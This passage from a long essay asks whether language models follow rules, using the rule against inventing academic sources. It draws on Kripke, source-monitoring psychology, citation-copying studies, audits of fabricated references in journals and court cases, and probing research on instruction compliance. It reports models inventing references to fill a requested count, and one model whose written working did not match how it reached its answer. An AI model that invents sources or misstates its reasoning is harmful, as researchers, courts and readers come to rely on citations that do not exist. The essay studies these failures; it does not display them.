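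A sceptic can still ask which pattern the group is tracking, since its members have corrected one another only finitely often. Pettit also reports Alexander Miller's suspicion that the story presupposes the rule-following it is meant to explain. But the story is mainly about how a rule can guide an agent who wants to get things right. In *Pettit’s Wittgenstein*, Pettit distinguishes this from the question of what makes a representation right or wrong, which arises even for a simple robot.

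A model that has only learned what references look like is in the pigeon's position. A model's response to disagreement could be evidence that it has learned more than this. Suppose one user correctly objects that the third paper about moss doesn't exist, and another wrongly says the same about a real paper. A system that merely gives in to objections will withdraw both references. A system that treats a paper's existence as something either it or the user can get wrong should search again, or stand by the real one. Pettit's account doesn't exclude machines in principle, but it requires conscious effort, which this behaviour would not prove.

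### Sums longer than the training examples

Barman and colleagues tested whether models extend the rule of addition. They took six pretrained models that are small by current standards, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and trained each of them further on 50,000 sums. The numbers had at most 6 digits for the smallest models and up to 30 for the largest. The researchers then lengthened the numbers by one to four digits, which doesn't change the rule. The percentages of correct answers for three of the models were:

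| Model and version | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM-135M, with number module | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with number module | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, with number module | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

On numbers of the lengths used in training, all six models were nearly perfect with an added module for representing numbers and scored between 30 and 99 percent without it. Accuracy collapsed on longer numbers with or without the module. The best result at three or four extra digits was 34 percent, from a version of Qwen3-0.6B with a device that lines up the digits in columns. The device contains no instructions for carrying, so this result is direct evidence that a built-in bias affects how a network generalizes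 from its examples.

Barman and colleagues overstate the connection when they write that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse. Kripke's argument would apply just as well to a model that added million-digit numbers perfectly, because its record of answers would still be finite. The experiment does provide real examples of something like quus, in networks whose answers mostly match addition up to roughly the trained length and then depart from it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate a failure to apply the rule from a failure to represent longer numbers.

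### Having the formula and using it

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave ten off-the-shelf models 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems, with the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models turned off. In their example, Janet has 16 new eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to turn this into the general formula (a − b − c)d. It then received its own formula and a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks, and had to calculate the answer.

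Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when solving the second problem directly, with 91.6 and 90.2 percent correct. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems and got the right answer to 181 of them. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, it again found 191 right formulas but only 90 right answers. A model can therefore form a correct general rule and fail to apply it. The main obstacle was probably the arithmetic, because Qwen3-32B did hardly better on the long numbers when it didn't have to use its formula (45.3 against 43.5 percent). Most people would also do badly on such numbers without pen and paper.

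Another test bears more directly on the difference between fitting a rule and following it. The researchers gave the models an explicit procedure for column addition and asked them to write out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote the correct steps for only 24 of those. For 55,900 + 40,560, its written steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. The answer fitted the rule, but something other than the written steps must have produced it. Similarly, a real reference at the end of a list of supposed checks doesn't prove that the checks led to it.

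### Proofs that a program can check

These results don't carry over to the strongest AI systems of late 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can compute with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys explicit logical rules. No one had proved the conjecture before, so the systems could not have copied a proof from their training text. This makes it hard to maintain that a model trained on finitely many examples can never apply explicit rules to new problems.

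However, Lean checks only the finished proof. It rejects a bad step whether a guess or careful reasoning produced it, and a system may submit many faulty attempts before one passes. A proof that passes fits the rules, and blind guessing would not have found it, but passing doesn't show how far the rules guided the search. Lean doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic either. Kripke argued that a machine is a finite object that can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designers meant.

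The success is also hard to repeat for the rule against inventing sources. Lean can check a formal proof from its text, but a program has to look beyond the text of a reference to tell whether the paper exists.

### Whether models stand outside the practice

Greater ability would make no difference if Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, is right. Fenoglio draws on Wittgenstein, Kripke and Brandom to argue that a model can produce correct output without following any standard of correctness:

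1. No fact about an isolated system determines what is correct. That takes a practice in which participants assess one another.
2. To take part in the practice, one has to be open to challenge and sanction, and bear the consequences.
3. When people use a language model, only the people assess the output, answer for it and decide what it counts as.
4. The model therefore has no place in the practice, however capable it becomes.

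Fenoglio calls this criterion positional and holds that no behaviour could satisfy it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

One can reply that post-training and users' corrections already form a practice of this kind. Raters reject responses, and training changes the model's parameters accordingly. Users object to a reference, and the model withdraws or defends it. A chatbot with many users is hardly isolated like Crusoe. Adults also correct children long before the children can correct anyone else or take responsibility for their mistakes. Kripke's conditions for saying that someone means plus require agreement in their answers, but they don't include Fenoglio's requirement, taken from Brandom, that the person assess others in return.

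Fenoglio could answer that children grow up to be critics themselves, while a model has no reputation to lose and a user's correction is lost when the conversation ends. These differences do make the practice one-sided. One-sided correction may be enough to separate correct references from incorrect ones, as it is when a child learns to add. But it isn't enough to make the model responsible, and a researcher who submits an invented reference has to answer for it even if a program wrote it.

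Even if post-training is a practice of correction, it does not necessarily enforce the rule against inventing sources. Raters who reward any source that looks real are enforcing only the rule that sources must look real, even if their written guidelines demand real ones. A university department does the same with its students if nobody looks up the references in their theses.

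## How people keep and break the rule about sources

A student can check a reference before handing in a thesis, even if the supervisor never checks any. The student has some sense of how far to trust their memory of the source, can search a library catalogue, and can leave the reference out.

A careful researcher might be asked for three papers on road salt and wall moss and told not to invent sources. The researcher thinks of two at once, because they have copies of both in a drawer. For the third, they remember only a surname and part of a title, and not where the name comes from. They search a database under two spellings and check the bibliographies of the other two papers. After half an hour, they send two references and a note that they could not find a third.

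Before opening any catalogue, the researcher had to decide which references needed looking up. That decision depends on two judgements about memory, and either could be wrong.

### Remembering where something came from

A researcher may think of a title because they have read the paper, because a colleague mentioned it, or because such a paper would probably have that title. Psychologists call telling these origins apart "source monitoring", where "source" means the origin of a memory, not a cited work. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the standard account in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They hold that memories don't include a record of their origin, so people infer it from what they remember. A memory of reading tends to include details such as the look of the page, while a memory of something imagined tends to include traces of the effort of thinking it up. People usually make this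 inference quickly and without noticing, though they can also reason it out.

In *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989), Lindsay and Johnson showed participants a picture of an office and then gave them a description to read, which for some participants mentioned objects that were not in the picture. One group then answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture, and the misled participants wrongly accepted some of the objects they had only read about. Another group had to say whether they remembered each object from the picture, the text, both or neither, and the misleading description had no such effect on them. The participants evidently had information about where their memories came from but neglected it when they only had to answer yes or no. However, Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane later found that some people still misattribute suggested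 objects when the test asks about their origin.

A request for papers on moss is more like the yes-or-no question, because people can answer it with any title that seems familiar. Researchers who also ask themselves where they read each title will probably catch some that they never saw anywhere.

### Sensing that one knows

The other judgement is the feeling of knowing, a sense that something is in memory although it won't come to mind. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience*, asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, they said whether they felt they knew the answer and would recognise it. They then did better on a multiple-choice test of the same questions where they had reported the feeling. The feeling is therefore some evidence that a person has stored an answer they can't retrieve at the moment.

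The feeling of knowing can also mislead. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) had participants practise arithmetic problems and decide, in under a second, whether to retrieve each answer from memory or calculate it. When familiar numbers appeared with a different operation, participants often chose to retrieve an answer they had never learned, because the familiar numbers made them feel they knew it. In the same way, a moss specialist could feel sure of knowing a paper on moss and road salt just because both subjects are familiar.

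People can't look up everything they believe, so they use how confident they feel to decide what to check. This saves a lot of time, but it lets some invented sources through, because people don't look up a paper that they misremember with confidence.

### Obeying when nobody enforces the rule

Being able to check a source doesn't make anyone check it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied willingness to obey rules in experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them online. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated that participants would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, and that the rule was to wait for green.

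Waiting at the traffic light cost participants about half of what they could have earned. They acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty. Even so, 70 percent waited. Some participants first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, which made the cost hard to overlook, and 58 percent of them waited. Habits from real traffic don't explain the result, because 60 percent also waited in an abstract version with a grey area and a cross instead of a traffic light.

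Gächter and colleagues distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, rewards and penalties, expectations about what others do and approve of, and concern for people a violation would affect. In the basic task, only respect and expectations give a reason to wait. To separate these two, the researchers asked other participants whether they would wait if different shares of people obeyed, from almost nobody to almost everybody. About 20 percent would wait in every case, 34 percent in none, and 31 percent only if enough others did. The rest showed no steady pattern.

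A further experiment added the other two motives in stages:

| Consequence of crossing on red | Participants who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 62% |
| The same, plus a 90% chance of losing them | 78% |

A likely penalty had a large effect, but more than half of the participants obeyed without one. Watching six others cross on red also reduced the share of participants who waited, from 77 percent among those who saw nobody else to 55 percent.

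The people who would wait no matter what others did are the most likely here to be following a rule because it is the rule. But Gächter and colleagues infer this motive from a pattern of choices, and some of these participants may have wanted to please the experimenters. Glüer and Wikforss would still ask whether the rule was part of the participants' reason for waiting.

The traffic-light rule is also much easier to keep than the source rule. Anyone can see whether a light is red, so people who cross know they are breaking the rule, whereas someone who cites a paper that doesn't exist usually believes it does. Checking takes time, and skipping it normally has no visible effect, because most of the papers that people remember or copy from colleagues are real. We can therefore infer little about how many people look up their references from their readiness to wait at a red light on a screen.

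### Citing without checking

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have checked whether the sources their colleagues cite support the claims they are cited for. In an early example, an article mentioned 42 patients, but its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a more serious one, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition.

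Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies. They estimated that 25.4 percent of references had an error of this kind and 11.9 percent had a serious one. Their 2025 update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and gives rates of 16.9 and 8.0 percent.

The lower figures reflect a change in counting. The update counts errors per quotation, where the first analysis mostly counted them per reference, and articles quote the same reference about 1.6 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per quotation, they got 17.0 percent. They found no improvement in authors' accuracy over four decades. The averages are rough, because individual studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to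 46 percent.

None of these errors breaks the source rule, because the cited works exist. Some have innocent causes, such as misreading a source or revising a sentence without updating its reference. But a writer who had just checked a work would be unlikely to cite it for a claim about a condition it never mentions.

More direct evidence comes from misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, used them to estimate how many authors copy references from other papers' bibliographies. Their main example is a famous physics paper from 1973, and the basic estimate works like this:

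1. The paper had 4,301 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint in the volume, page or year.
2. There were only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Two authors will rarely mistype a page number in the same way by chance, so the other 151 cases were probably copies.
3. On average, each original misprint therefore led to 151 ÷ 45, or about 3.4, copies.
4. Someone who copies a reference doesn't know whether it contains a misprint. Correct references should therefore be copied about as often as wrong ones.
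5. That makes 3.4 copies for every reference that someone took from the original, so the share taken from the original is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.4), or about 23 percent.

Simkin and Roychowdhury studied twelve well-known papers in *Theory of citing* (2011) and concluded that authors copy about 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations. Their estimate of the share of citers who read the original paper falls only to 22 percent when they allow for new misprints that people make while copying.

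Critics objected that authors can read a paper and still copy its reference from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare but concede that they can't strictly disprove it. The objection matters for estimating how much scientists read, but it matters less for the source rule, because an author who repeated the wrong page number had not checked the reference against the original, whether or not they had read the paper. The estimate also depends on very famous papers, the only ones with enough misprints to count, and authors may be more careful with obscure works.

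Authors who copy without checking can also spread a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. The publisher Elsevier used a made-up example to show authors how to format a reference: "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, from 2000. Anne-Wil Harzing described the case in *The Mystery of the Phantom Reference* (2017), after the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg had tried to find the article. Nearly 400 papers in the citation index Web of Science cited it. Most were conference papers, and their authors had apparently typed over a template and left the example in the list. These authors hadn't misremembered a source or tried to deceive anyone, and they and their reviewers probably never looked at that line.

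Decades before chatbots existed, Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary". Mogull (2017) quotes the warning in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*.

### When a program supplies the reference

An author who pastes a chatbot's references into a manuscript is also copying without checking, but some of those references may be invented. Two large audits have tried to measure how often invented references end up in published work.

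Topaz and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million articles from the biomedical index PubMed. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91 percent had only one or two fabricated references. The researchers used AI to distinguish fabricated references from formatting errors and validated the method on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that too few details were available to judge how reliable the method was.

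Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They searched two large databases for each title, removed references to non-academic works, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, for example because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers treated only the increase over this earlier level as a sign of invented references. They estimated that the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone if the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

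The audits show a sharp rise in invented references from mid-2024, but their estimates differ widely. Topaz and colleagues identified 4,406 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 22,000. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate in PubMed Central in August 2025 at 0.27 percent, or about one in 370. The first figure includes earlier years, when invented references were rarer, but this explains only part of the gap. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that Topaz and colleagues missed many invented references because they excluded those without a working identifier. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high, since it would also include the effect of anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022.

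On either estimate, invented references in medical journals are much rarer than misleading citations of real papers. They are also spread thinly across many papers, which suggests that ordinary authors accept a few bad references among good ones. On the preprint server arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had previously published about 62 percent fewer papers than senior authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors find it harder to notice when a paper doesn't exist. Newcomers have read less, so they have less reason to be suspicious of a title they don't recognize.

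Later checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. They also looked at 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. The published versions still contained 85 percent of the invented references. Coauthors, reviewers and editors may each assume that someone else has checked them.

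### Blame for not checking

An author who pastes in an invented reference without knowing it has not lied, and editors and researchers disagree about what to call the fault and how to penalize it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many cases were probably honest mistakes, and would correct a paper where one or two invented references are incidental. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract every paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors take responsibility for the entire content. Renee Hoch of the publisher PLOS points out that research misconduct by definition involves intent. None of them argues that authors may leave the checking of references to a language model.

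English courts have dealt with the same fault. In a housing case against the London Borough of Haringey, lawyers relied on five cases that did not exist. *England: Lawyers who cited fake cases referred to regulators* (Irish Legal News) reports that Mr Justice Ritchie called this "appalling professional misbehaviour", found that the lawyers had tried to mislead the court, and sent his judgment to their regulators. The High Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) explains that a second hearing followed under the court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to it. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by October 2026, including only those that somebody noticed.

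In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, admitted that it too had cited nonexistent cases, using two produced by AI in an extradition appeal. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, they first appeared in a document by the service, and a junior barrister then carried them over into another. Nobody spotted them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal. The barrister later questioned them, shortly before the other side did. According to the Law Gazette, the service apologised and told the court that it had not intended to mislead anyone.

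A few months later the High Court heard a challenge to the service's decision to continue prosecuting a child. The senior crown prosecutor's written record of that decision cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that everyone involved agreed no such case existed. The prosecutor said the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision.

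If that is right, the source was real but cited with the wrong name and year. But the child's lawyers argued that the legal principles in the record could not be found in the 2009 decision either. The judges did not set out how *R v J* got into the record, and people's explanations of their own conduct are often unreliable, so it is unclear whether a chatbot, a faulty memory or something else produced the citation. The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome, because what mattered was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law.

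These reactions imply that people are expected to look up what they cite, not to remember it perfectly. They can be blamed for failing to because a search usually takes only minutes. Many authors don't check, judging by the misprints they copy and the invented papers they let through. Anyone comparing a language model with "a person" therefore has to say whether they mean a researcher who checks or an author who copies. People without access to a catalogue have an excuse for not looking a paper up, but they can still leave it out or mark it as unchecked.

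## Which parts of an instruction a model can satisfy from text alone

Like a researcher without a catalogue, a language model without search can't look anything up. It can still do much of what a user asks, because many requirements concern only the words of the reply.

### How an instruction acts on the reply

Because the source rule stays in the context, it can affect every token of the reply to the moss request. If c is the context and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is:

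P(reply | c) = P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c, r₁) × P(r₃ | c, r₁, r₂) × …

The rule is part of c in every factor, but each factor after the first also depends on what the model has already written. When the network computes the first word of a third reference, its input contains the rule, the request for three papers, and two finished references followed by a "3."

The network combines these influences through attention, which computes how much weight each earlier token gets at each step. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* describes obedience as a competition between the instruction and patterns in the rest of the context, and proves that, under this description, giving the instruction more attention makes it harder to override. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that rewording a prompt changes how strongly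 it activates the parts of the network that represent the task. Some failures occur because the representation of a different task dilutes the signal for the intended one.

An instruction can make an unwanted continuation less likely but can't rule it out. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) makes this point about programming, where an instruction to use one spelling of a command instead of another reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The risk of at least one error also grows with the length of a list. If the rule against inventing sources cut the chance of an invented reference to 10 percent at each of three places, independently, about 27 percent of such lists would still contain at least one (1 − 0.9³). When the software always picks the most probable token, the rule changes the reply only if it changes which token is most probable.

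Developers can exclude tokens altogether by adding a separate program that removes every token that would break a formal rule before the software chooses one. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) tested such a filter on structured descriptions of car software. When the required structure was stated only in the prompt, 45 of 60 outputs had it. When the filter was added, all 60 did. In every output the researchers audited, the filter had removed the network's highest-ranked token at 7 to 10 steps, so at those steps the output followed the rule because of the filter.

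### Signs of obedience before the answer

Researchers have also tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether it will follow an instruction. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) did this with probes, simple classifiers trained on the activity, which they read before the answer began. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes scored between about 0.74 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new types of instruction they did little better than guessing, and the signal depended on how the prompt was phrased. The models tested were small and are now outdated.

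Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, also found no general signal. They tested nine requirements in three models, and a probe trained on all nine did worse than most of the probes trained on just one. Probes could detect from the first layers whether a text met a formal requirement, such as a word count, but needed later layers for requirements about meaning, such as topic or sentiment.

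Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes did no better than guessing before the answer began. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write but don't plan it in advance. However, the researchers ran finished answers through the network, taken from a fixed collection that several models and human writers had produced. A network can't show in advance whether someone else's text will comply, so the result is weak evidence against planning and doesn't contradict Heo and colleagues.

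*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the system prompt gave one instruction and the user's message gave an incompatible one, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. In three models, a probe that read the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction would win with 93 to 97 percent accuracy, before the model answered. For Llama-3.1-8B, even a classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict and how they were presented reached 80 percent, compared with 97 percent for the probe.

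A signal that can be read from a network's activity does not necessarily determine the outcome. When the researchers pushed the activity in the direction that best separated the two outcomes, the network's behaviour hardly changed. But pushing it along the average of four other probes raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent.

All these experiments used requirements that a reader can check from the answer alone. They don't show whether anything inside a network indicates that the reference it is about to write belongs to a real paper. Finding that out takes a different kind of probe.

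### Requirements on the page and in the world

A program given only the reply can count the references, check their format and extract the years, but it can't verify that the papers exist.

| Requirement | What one needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Three references | The reply |
| Authors, title, journal and year for each | The reply |
| Only papers from 2020 to 2025 | The reply for the printed years, a catalogue for the real ones |
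| Only works that exist | A catalogue, or the works themselves |
| Only works that support the claim | The works themselves |

The rule against inventing sources combines both kinds of requirement. A reader can tell from the text alone whether a reply leaves out a citation, but whether it should leave one out depends on whether the source exists.

Without that condition, the rule would be easy to keep. The 3,030 replies in which Naser found no formal citations came from prompts that forbade them. The system prompt included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's message repeated the ban. Because every prompt in the experiment mentioned citations, it can't support Naser's conclusion that models don't cite unless asked, and that the request itself therefore causes the inventions. It does show that ten commercial models can follow an instruction to cite nothing,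 but to cite only real sources they also need information that their own text doesn't contain.

*Decode-Time Grammars* describes a similar limit in programming. An ordinary grammar can require a name wherever a program refers to a buffer, a reserved area of memory, but it can't require that the program has declared a buffer with that name. A filter can enforce this by checking the list of declared names when the reference comes up. The same check for references to papers would need a catalogue of everything ever published, which a closed-book model doesn't have.

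In tasks without citations, too, a model can meet the stated form but get the content wrong, or the reverse. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) therefore scores whether an answer is of the right type for the instruction separately from whether it is correct. *CircuChain* (2026) gave models electrical circuit problems and told them which conventions to use, such as those for the direction of a current. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same overall accuracy, 66 and 65 percent. But GPT-5 failed only by breaking the conventions, in 34 percent of subtasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 broke them in 7 percent and got the physics or mathematics wrong in 28 percent.

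### References from the right years to papers that don't exist

Zhao, Tang and Qian measured this split for references. They wrote 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports…", 24 in each of six groups of subjects from medicine to the humanities. Four models answered each question with an academic paragraph and a reference list, without search and under five conditions:

1. The baseline prompt requested exactly five references.
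2. The year-range prompt also required them to fall within certain years.
3. The survey prompt requested an overview of three or four lines of research, with eight references.
4. The non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents.
5. The combined prompt included all these constraints and requested eight references.

This gave 2,880 replies with 17,443 references. A program looked up each reference in two databases and scored the best match:

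score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × journal or conference

Each term measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference with a score of at least 0.85 counted as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything in between as unresolved. The percentages of references confirmed to exist were:

| Model | Baseline | Year range | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
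| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

In the two conditions with a rule about years, at most 2.7 percent of any model's references fell outside the required range. But the share of confirmed references dropped sharply, a pattern Zhao, Tang and Qian call "compliance without substance". Checking only the format and dates would not have revealed the problem.

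The true shares of real papers are probably somewhat higher, because between 36 and 61 percent of the references in each cell of the table were unresolved and a few of those were real. Unresolved cases don't fully explain the drop, though, because the share labelled as fabricated also rose, from 15.7 to 34.7 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1 to 45.1 percent for GPT-4o. When the researchers redistributed the unresolved references based on a manual check, every constraint still had an effect in the same direction.

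Every range of years ended in 2025, and half of them covered five years or less, so the prompts steered the models towards the papers they had probably seen least of in training. We therefore can't infer that a rule about years in itself makes models invent references, and a range in the 1990s might have led to fewer invented ones. Naser found a similar pattern by requesting either "seminal and foundational" or "recent and influential" papers. The databases had no close match for 55.0 percent of the references to seminal papers and 74.1 percent of those to recent ones, and all ten models did worse on recent work. Adding a demand doesn't always make results worse. Claude Sonnet did better on the survey prompt than at baseline, perhaps because a broad subject gave it more real papers to draw on.

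The study is good evidence that a model can meet the formal part of a request while failing the factual part. However, the models are older, and none of the five conditions forbade inventing references, so the study doesn't test whether models follow that instruction.

### When the request for a number conflicts with the source rule

A model can follow both "give five references" and "don't invent any" if it can name five real papers on the subject. If it can name only two, it has to either give fewer than five or invent the other three.

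A careful human reader would hardly see a conflict between the request for five references and the rule against inventing sources. The rule covers the case where no real source turns up, so it works as an exception to the request, and the right answer is two references with an apology. In a language model, both instructions affect the probabilities of the output, and nothing guarantees that the exception takes precedence. The number even has an advantage, because after two references anyone can see from the text that three are missing, while any sign that the model has run out of real papers has to come from its parameters. Training may add to the imbalance, since a program that scores replies can count references without a catalogue, which makes the number much easier to reward than the existence of the works.

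The models that Zhao, Tang and Qian tested almost always gave roughly the requested number of references, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 when the prompt requested five and 7.3 to 8.0 when it requested eight. Under the combined prompt, GPT-4o still averaged 7.4 references per reply, and one in 200 of them was confirmed to exist. None of these prompts told the models to give fewer references than requested, so the results show how strongly a requested number influences them, but not that it would override an explicit rule against inventing sources.

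The prompts in Naser's audit did contain the conflict. For questions that models had to answer from memory, the system prompt included the sentences "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." Naser reports fabrication rates from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the first sentence didn't prevent models from inventing papers.

These rates overstate invention, however, because they include every reference without a close match in three databases. Most of these were near matches, and when an AI model with web search checked 75 near matches, it classified 71 as real. Counting near matches as real lowers the range to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent. But the rates also appear to include references that models picked from a list of candidates in another part of the audit. This easier task probably lowered the overall rates, since the average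 over all references was about 42 percent, compared with 55.0 and 74.1 percent for papers recalled from memory.

The two GPT-5 models in the audit had the lowest rates and also cited much less, giving 3,555 and 3,293 references in total, while the other eight models each gave between 6,802 and 8,952. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. We would expect this pattern if a model put "papers you are confident exist" ahead of "at least 8". But every prompt in the audit included the sentence about confidence, so these models might have cited just as few papers without it.

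Studies of other conflicts suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models, all of which followed each instruction at least 94 percent of the time when it stood alone. When two instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in anywhere from 10 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96 percent of their answers. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined up to 20 requirements in one prompt and found that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the requirements, some of which interfered with others. A user can avoid at least one such conflict by asking for "up to five" references.

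### A person without a library

One interpretation of these results is that the models merely match patterns. They get the visible features of a reference list right but fail at the one thing that makes it useful. On this view, a system that understood what references are for would put that first. Shanahan (2022) provides a premise for this interpretation in *Talking About Large Language Models*, where he argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences.

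But a person without a library could also meet only the formal requirements. Suppose a scholar in a room with no books or internet has to write a paragraph with exactly five references from the last five years, and nobody has mentioned leaving any out. The scholar can count the references and keep the years in range, but can't check whether a half-remembered title belongs to a real paper. If some of the five turned out not to exist, nobody would conclude that the scholar doesn't understand what a reference is.

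This reply shows that we can't infer mere matching from form, though it doesn't show that the scholar and the model are alike. Many scholars would list the two papers they were sure of and explain why there were no more, even without permission to list fewer. Others would bluff, as students sometimes do in exams. GPT-4o behaved like the bluffers, filling all five places under the year-range prompt even though only 1.9 percent of its references were confirmed. Unlike the careful scholar, it left nothing out, but an experiment can test this difference fairly only if it permits the model to cite nothing.

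The models' successes also required more than "mere matching". The databases confirmed 38.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's references at baseline. A model that had learned only what references look like would almost never produce a real combination of title, authors and year, so Claude Sonnet had retained facts about particular papers and could use them in its answers.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against another reading of the phrase, that models obey only when they would have done the same thing anyway. It tested 12 frontier models on programming tasks and singled out rules that oppose the models' defaults, which were established partly by running tasks without the rule. The models kept between 66.1 and 78.6 percent of these rules, 3.6 to 7.4 points below their scores on all rules. Coincidence therefore makes models look slightly more obedient than they are,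 but if it explained most of their obedience, they would break most of the rules that oppose their defaults. Another AI model helped to judge about 87 percent of the cases, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for unstated requirements. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. The researchers then tested models on pairs of questions, one with a hidden requirement of this kind and one without. All ten models scored higher on ordinary accuracy than on the pairs, because a model that always gives the cautious answer is often right without considering the requirement.

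The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues wrote their rules into the prompt, while Li and colleagues left the models to supply the requirement from their knowledge of the world. The rule against inventing sources falls between these cases, because the user states the condition but a closed-book model has to work out from its parameters whether a paper meets it.

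## Whether a model can tell a real source from an invented one

A closed-book model may be able to tell a real paper from an invented one, though people often argue that it can't because it consults no database. A scholar without a library consults no database either, but may still be sure of one paper and doubtful about another. A paper cited in thousands of training texts has influenced the model's parameters many times, while a nonexistent paper has normally never influenced them. If this difference affects the network's activity or output when it writes a reference, the model has some information about which of its references are real. Researchers have looked for such information both in what models write and in their internal activity.

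### Asking who wrote the paper

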